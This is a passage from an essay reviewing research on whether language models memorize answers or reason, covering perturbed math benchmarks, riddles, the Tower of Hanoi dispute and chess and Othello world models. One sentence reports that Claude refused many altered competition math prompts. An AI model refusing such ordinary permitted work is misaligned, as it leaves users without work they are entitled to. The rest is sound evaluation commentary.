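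In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Each row of the table makes a different change to this question, starting from the version without the small kiwis. Only the small kiwis come from GSM-Symbolic, and the other changes are illustrations. "Stored answer" means the model recognises the question, even loosely, and repeats the answer it learned. The heuristic doubles Friday's number, adds up the three days and subtracts anything described as smaller.

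| Change | Right answer | Stored answer | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Maria picks plums instead | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Friday's number is 31 | 151 | 190 | 151 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are small | 190 | 190 | 185 |
| On Sunday Oliver picks enough to double his total | 204 | 190 | 190 |
| An entirely new problem | depends on the problem | none | right if the recipe fits |

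A model with a general procedure should get every row right. If a number changes, a model reciting a stored answer will get the question wrong, but one using the heuristic will still get it right. An irrelevant clause misleads the heuristic but leaves the stored answer correct, so a model that fails on that row is probably not just reciting. When the method has to change, recitation and the heuristic both give 190, so the evaluator has to read the model's working to tell them apart. Changing the names causes errors only if the model needs the exact wording.

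Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for signs of memorization by checking whether models still gave the original answer after a question was altered. They took grade-school questions that three open models could answer without written reasoning, then changed one number in each. On the English questions, the models gave the original answer 27–32% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 16–25% of the time when they could reason first.

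These figures are an upper limit on recall. About a tenth of the edited questions happened to keep the same answer, and the models had ten attempts at each question, so they could have given some old answers by chance. After Liu and colleagues reworded the questions without changing the numbers, the largest model got 81% right when answering immediately and 99% after reasoning. These models seem to have stored some answers, but could usually work them out when allowed to write out their reasoning.

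### Is the altered question harder?

The most common objection to perturbed tests is that editing a question may have made it harder or ambiguous. The 2024 GSM-Symbolic scores show where this matters.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
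| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The small drops in the middle column are poor evidence for this, because a model that gets 85% of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on any given set of 100. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that several of Mirzadeh and colleagues' results were not statistically significant.

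Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but replied that a model that really understood a question would get every renamed version right, so variation is itself a sign of weakness. That standard is too high, since a model that follows a general procedure but occasionally makes mistakes would also show variation.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The altered questions tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several models. Only two of the 20 seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

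Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic and found that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. This small difference grows when a question takes several calculations. With five, the chance of getting them all right is 94.6% on GSM8K and 91.8% on the altered questions. That alone could account for nearly three points of the model's eight-point drop.

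The drops in the last column are far too large for chance or arithmetic to explain, but ambiguous wording might account for part of them. (Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that lengthen the calculation, but failures that grow with length raise separate problems, as the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows.) The kiwi question is clear enough, since small kiwis are still kiwis. Another question gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins, then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. The models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned for a reason. Giving the same questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from wording like this.

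### When the old method no longer works

A model may have learned a method that works for one kind of question and apply it to others where it doesn't work. Changing only a question's names and numbers can't reveal this, because the method still works. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore made two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The original method solves one version but fails on the other, though both involve similarly small changes in wording.

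In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were in consecutive seats? Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be in any of the ten seats, with the first on either side and the third on the other. That gives 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, so the probability is 1/36.

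Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its wrong attempts, it treated the condition as requiring only three consecutive seats, then followed the original solution to get 1/12.

| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
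| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The clearest sign of memorization is in the last row. Some of the original problems came from the MATH benchmark's training set and the rest from its test set. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of the altered versions. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the altered versions. This is the pattern to expect from a model that has stored solutions to particular problems and can do little else.

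The o1-mini model's score didn't fall when the old method still worked, but it fell about 16 points when the method didn't. Huang and colleagues deliberately made the problems where it didn't work harder, for example by raising the degrees of polynomials or making numbers too large for trial and error. Any solver should do worse on such problems, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model applies methods blindly.

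Their reading of the models' errors is more direct evidence. They examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorized methods or assumptions. These samples are small, and the judgment is partly subjective. For most models, fewer than 10% of all errors on the harder set repeated the original problem's answer. In those cases, the models rarely recited the old solution word for word, and more often ignored the changed condition.

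One of their experiments comes closer to holding difficulty constant. They gave the models the original problem with its solution, followed by the harder version. For large proprietary models, this corrected 24–40% of their earlier errors but introduced new errors equal to 18–40% of that earlier total. The harder problem was the same with and without the example, so its difficulty can't explain the new errors. The result suggests that a familiar solution can mislead a model about a problem it could otherwise solve, although some answers would change between any two runs.

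### How newer models do

GSM-Symbolic's scores no longer describe current AI, though people still cite the paper as if they did. That habit prompted *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about retesting the paper's claims. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies edits of graded strength to the same 100 questions. When the edits add distracting material, the performance of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, collapses, but that of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash does not.

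Results on harder problems are similar for the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. Frontier models mostly kept their accuracy, but open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of theirs on average. Claude was an exception because it refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score but isn't evidence about how it does mathematics.

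Less capable models can still be sensitive to trivial edits. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), changing a character's name or writing "5 dollars" for "$5" altered the answers of three widely used models on 28.8–45.1% of problems. Some answers may have changed from wrong to right, so accuracy may have fallen by less than that.

### Riddles without the trick

Strong models can also misapply a familiar pattern, as an experiment with riddles shows. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 trick riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the new version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

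Nine models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, their answers assumed a trick that wasn't there. A heuristic such as "a question phrased like a riddle needs a clever answer" would produce such errors.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the questions to 100 people, who got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. So the altered questions weren't harder for people, and the wording didn't keep most people from seeing the plain answer. This control is better than those in the mathematics tests described so far, except GSM1k's. It is still imperfect because the people had no time limit, while the models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation without extended reasoning. The result may not hold for models that can use extended reasoning.

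The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But the models differed greatly.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
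|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same share of riddles and did almost equally well on the real ones, but their scores on the altered ones differed by more than 50 points. Memorizing a riddle evidently makes the mistake more likely but not inevitable. An evaluator couldn't have used the models' scores on the real riddles, or the amount they had memorized, to predict which of the two would fail.

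### Real names and invented ones

A model reasoning about a text may already have stored knowledge of its subject. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on that knowledge. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules that kept events in order and totals adding up, so the questions required the same steps as before.

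The prompt included the text, so the models didn't need to remember anything about the topic. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented details. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 points. But when models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article, so simply recalling the real answers isn't the main explanation for the drop.

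It isn't clear that reasoning suffers. On questions that only required finding a fact stated in the text, GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7.0 points when the answers were changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 9.3, slightly more than the 8.1 it lost on the reasoning questions. Perhaps unfamiliar names are harder for models to keep track of, as they can be for people, or perhaps having already learned a fact helps a model find it in the text. Either would lower a model's scores even if it reasoned the same way about both versions.

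### Problems nobody had solved

Using unsolved problems seems to avoid the need to match one question to another, but somebody has to establish that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers containing the solutions. His site had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

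Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from finding a proof. It also doesn't require the model to have memorized the answer, since a system can find it during the test, on the internet or elsewhere in its environment. This problem is called *solution contamination*, and keeping the answer out of the training data doesn't prevent it.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The technology news site The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

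The model couldn't have recalled this answer, because nobody had found it. The literature instead contained Erdős's conjecture that the opposite was true. An unnoticed disproof might in principle have existed, as with the problems in October, but specialists are much less likely to have missed one for a famous conjecture than for an obscure entry in a long list.

This rules out lookup of the whole answer, but the model may still have recalled known theorems and techniques and combined them, as mathematicians do. The result also doesn't show that the model has a general procedure for mathematics. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, so anyone looking for proofs has to rely partly on heuristics about what to try. Using heuristics to find a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct.

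The disproof also leaves open how reliable the model is. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. To estimate the reliability of the model that produced the disproof, we would need to know how many problems it tried, how many attempts it made and how often it offered a faulty proof.

How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the results. Mathematicians can discard 99 faulty proofs and keep the good one, so even a very unreliable model can make discoveries. Someone who relies on a model's calculations without checking them needs it to be right almost every time, and solving a famous problem is weak evidence that it will be.

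## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models failed completely on large versions of some simple puzzles, in which one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. People have argued about the reason ever since. A model may lack a procedure for the puzzle, or it may have one and make a mistake while carrying it out, and either could produce a score of zero.

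In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) mainly tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers chose four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
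| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks, taking only the top block of a stack | roughly proportional to n |

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

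The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed. Most were still well below their output limit. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt hardly changed the puzzle size at which they collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the result as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

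### A short procedure with a long answer

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n disks to the third peg, move the top n − 1 to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Moving n − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the instructions apply again and again until only one disk is left to move. If T(n) is the number of moves, then

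T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. If a solver uses this procedure, gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
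| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 1.7% | 66% |

So a solver with the right procedure and 99.9% accuracy per move would still fail at ten disks almost two times in three.

If a model's error rate per move stays constant, each additional disk roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, so its success rate can drop suddenly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.3% of moves right and should solve nine disks only 3% of the time. A batch of 25 attempts would then have a more than 40% chance of containing no successes. The collapse at nine disks that Shojaee and colleagues report could therefore happen without any change in the model's method.

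They argue that random choice between possible next tokens isn't the main cause of the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they made it always choose the most likely token. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks. Removing random choice eliminates one source of slips, but the most likely token can itself be wrong. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle should also be nearly identical without random choice, so the test amounts to little more than one attempt at each size.

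### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credits to Claude Opus. It argues that the models ran into limits on answer length. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway.

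Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made wrong moves long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 or 50. This is good evidence against output limits as the explanation, since a list that stops too soon needn't contain a wrong move. But it isn't evidence against slips, because at a constant error rate of 1% per move, the first error would come around move 100 on average, however long the full solution was.

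One of their observations fits a constant error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Chance could account for some of this, because at an error rate of 1% about 39% of attempts would fail within 50 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They usually moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. This looks more like losing the plan than making an isolated slip, because the standard solution never returns to an earlier position.

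Lawsen's other main objection was correct. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures on these puzzles against them. They have since restricted the analysis to smaller puzzles. They reply that their main finding survives, because performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where a solution exists.

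When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution takes 197 crossings but is easy, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. This method doesn't work with a three-person boat, and the model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat of that size, although the solution is far shorter. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple used for three pairs, so the early collapse in Apple's tests was not common to all reasoning models of the time.

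### When the model may write a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. A model that can't list 255 moves without error can still produce a correct list more than a hundred times as long by writing a program for a computer to run.

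Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure whether models can follow a long chain of steps themselves. They also point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare giving a model tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that a model reasoned, since the model could have memorized it. But even a memorized program is a general procedure that works for any number of disks when a computer runs it, so asking for more disks can't reveal whether the model worked the program out. A better test would be a puzzle with a new rule, such as a peg that accepts disks from only one of the other pegs, because the textbook program would fail.

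Without tools, the puzzle measures how reliably a model carries out steps by itself. As with addition done without a calculator, failure is then weak evidence of what someone could do with the model and a computer.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help them solve it. In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objected that this algorithm appears so often in training data that the models have already learned it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying an algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But their algorithm for that puzzle is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to find the solution, so this is a poor test of whether it can carry out a known solution.

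### Where the errors fall

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a much more direct rule. If the first 1 from the right in the binary form of k is in position n, the nth-smallest disk moves at step k. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized list of moves would be wrong, and asked for only the first part of the ten-disk solution, varying its length. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as they were asked for more moves. Since the models had the rule, it is unlikely that they failed because they didn't know the method.

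Independent errors didn't fit the results well either. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that small errors in the model's attention build up over the length of a task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, the accuracy for a task of length c simplifies to

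accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% for 100 moves, 67% for 300 and 10% for 1,000. Independent errors that also gave 67% at 300 moves would give 88% at 100 and 26% at 1,000. The new formula predicts a longer run of near-perfect scores and then a steeper fall, even if the method stays the same.

Raju and Netrapalli fitted the two numbers separately for each model and task, so a good fit supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The fit failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Accuracy followed the curve once the prompt made the model work digit by digit. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, an irregular error curve may be a sign of an inconsistent procedure.

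A model's behavior after an error is another clue. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, without extended reasoning. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. Every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution moves the smallest disk, so the model had chosen the wrong disk. It continued with invalid moves and reported after move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 63 moves for six disks and 127 for seven.

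*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task to study how earlier errors affect later answers. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one by one and asked for a running total, so the models didn't need to plan or recall anything from training. When the conversation contained planted wrong totals, models without extended reasoning, including very large ones, made more mistakes on later steps, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

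When one error makes later errors more likely, the calculation that assumes independent errors is too optimistic about long tasks, but this doesn't mean that the model lacks a procedure. In the same study, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per addition. The same accuracy per move would be enough to solve the ten-disk puzzle 90% of the time, although GPT-5 may not be as accurate at moving disks as it is at addition.

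### A million moves, and a few hard ones

If models fail at large towers because slips accumulate, catching each slip as it happens should prevent the failure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning. In each request, the model received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. Their system repeated the request until one answer had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more often wrong.

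If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of a perfect solution without voting. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The actual system solved the puzzle without an error.

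The model's error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. This is strong evidence that larger towers require more moves, not harder ones. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could have produced the whole solution on its own, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and a program kept track of the position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also divided the puzzle into short requests, but they used essentially Apple's original prompts and no voting, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed.

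Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, forbade tools, and measured errors at each step. Eight disks and fifteen checkers a side both take 255 moves, so the puzzles can be compared at equal length. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping with fifteen checkers a side, both o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 got most steps right almost every time, but on a few steps they failed more than half the time.

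At those steps, the models usually chose a legal and correct move but wrote down the resulting board wrongly. In a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 to add one. These are execution errors, but they are systematic, so taking more votes only confirms the wrong answer. With thirteen checkers a side, voting never got o4-mini to a complete solution.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless got its hardest step right every time when it started two moves earlier, compared with half the time when it started at that step. Pushkin and Abbé used this in a system that prompts the model for eight moves at a time and compares overlapping answers. The system raised o4-mini's success rate with thirteen checkers a side from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2 solved seventeen a side (323 moves) in 80% of attempts.

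GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these studies and is no longer among the strongest, so the results don't show where current models would fail. But they show that a model can have the right strategy, choose the right moves and still score zero on a test of the whole solution because it miscounts a row of checkers.

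## Chess and Go: rare positions and a hidden weakness

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is, whereas a larger Tower of Hanoi is a longer version of a familiar puzzle. The same chess rules govern openings that people have played thousands of times and positions that have never occurred in a game. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used this range of positions to test five language models.

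### Less and less precedent

The experiment used three sets of 500 chess positions. Each familiar position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The near-familiar positions are the result of each side making ten random legal moves from the usual start, and none is in the database. For the random positions, a program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board. The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move without using tools.

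Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, graded the moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

loss = value of the position before the move − value after it, between 0 and 1,000

A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

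| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (August 2025) | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

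Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Their rows use standard chess notation, while the GPT rows give each move by its start and end squares. When the GPT models without extended reasoning used standard notation, they made illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions, and their legal moves in those positions were no better than random legal moves.

The worse moves might just reflect harder positions, since Leela Chess Zero, a specialist chess program, also had an average loss that ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. The rules are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps. Someone who knows the rules might need longer in a strange position but shouldn't break them more often. That expectation is reasonable,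 but the researchers didn't test it by giving these positions to people.

### One neglected rule

The same rules apply to all the positions, but the random ones test the rule about check much more often. The player to move is in check, meaning the king is under attack, in 54% of random positions, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions and 3.4% of near-familiar ones. A player in check must end the attack, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. A model that moved every piece correctly but ignored check would rarely make an illegal move in familiar positions but would often make one in random positions.

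This heuristic explains many of the illegal moves. Positions with the king in check account for 57–97% of those in the random set, depending on the model. In one such position, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight, although the king was in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with the king in check but only 0.9% of the others.

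Being in check doesn't fully explain the weaker models' illegal moves. When the king was not in check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones. Claude's 72% rate is partly due to long answers. It didn't follow the instruction to return only a move and a short reason, and 40% of its answers to random positions hit a length limit. Without those answers, its rate is 54%.

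### What extra reasoning bought

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, using about 3,400 tokens per position; by 85% in near-familiar ones, using about 11,800; and by 65% in random ones, using about 17,000. The average reduction per 1,000 tokens was therefore 22.5%, 7.2% and 3.8%, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

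Their measure is a poor basis for that conclusion. A loss cannot fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play on the random positions would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Measured in centipawns, the order is reversed. Each 1,000 tokens saved about 12 centipawns in familiar positions and 32 in random ones, where there was much more loss to remove. The drop in illegal moves from 65% to 12% also suggests that GPT-5 could apply the rules in strange positions far better than its quick answers indicated. These models all have stronger successors, so the rates are out of date.

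### A readable board made of local rules

To choose legal moves reliably, a model has to keep track of the board. Researchers have examined how a much smaller network does this in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the disc placed traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

The network comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It received only lists of moves and was never shown a board. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has about 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its moves were almost always legal even when a quarter of the possible games were missing from training, which has already ruled out recall of whole games.

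*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the board. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal state, can classify each square as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's or none. From the end of the fourth of eight layers, it is right more than 99% of the time. When researchers alter the internal state so that the probe's output shows a different board, the network's predicted moves change to suit that board. On this interpretation, the network works out the position and then applies the rules to it.

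The second reading is based on how the network arrives at that picture. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, though later layers usually correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, and succeeded fairly well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then disabled the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs. For squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8% of cases. The neurons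 evidently do what their rules describe, but most moves survived, so the network must have other ways to find them.

The two readings are compatible because one describes what the network represents and the other describes how it computes that representation. Many small rules can add up to something more general, as with the bags of heuristics in arithmetic. Only about a thousand patterns of discs can make a move legal on an 8 × 8 board, and a network with a reliable detector for every one would have a general procedure for boards of that size. Game-playing networks can also learn more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents its best future moves, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations.

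The readings predict different failures. A network that updated the board by one rule should be about equally reliable in all positions. One that adds up fallible local rules should fail where several of them are wrong at once, and such positions may be too rare to turn up in a random sample of games.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions in chess. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of chess moves. They call a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, but a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

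On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play Black against a program designed to provoke illegal moves. On each turn, the program plays the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

Against a model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that moved at random got one in 67%, and one that played the moves the model itself preferred got one in 17%. (These are rates per game, so they should be higher than rates per move.)

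A model trained on 16 million human games did much better when games began with openings from its training data, failing in 11% of games against random moves and just under 40% against the searching opponent. When games began with 30 random moves by each side, the rates rose to 50% and 86%. Its lower failure rates had therefore depended partly on playing from positions similar to those in human games.

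Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that aims to make the probe misread the position. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent did worse than random moves. In 86% of the cases where the model made an illegal move against it, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read. The information needed to reject the move was therefore usually present, but the model's output didn't depend on it. So being able to read the board from a model is weak evidence that the model will play legally. This doesn't refute the Othello experiments, because the probe reads the last layer, where a model may already have finished using the board.

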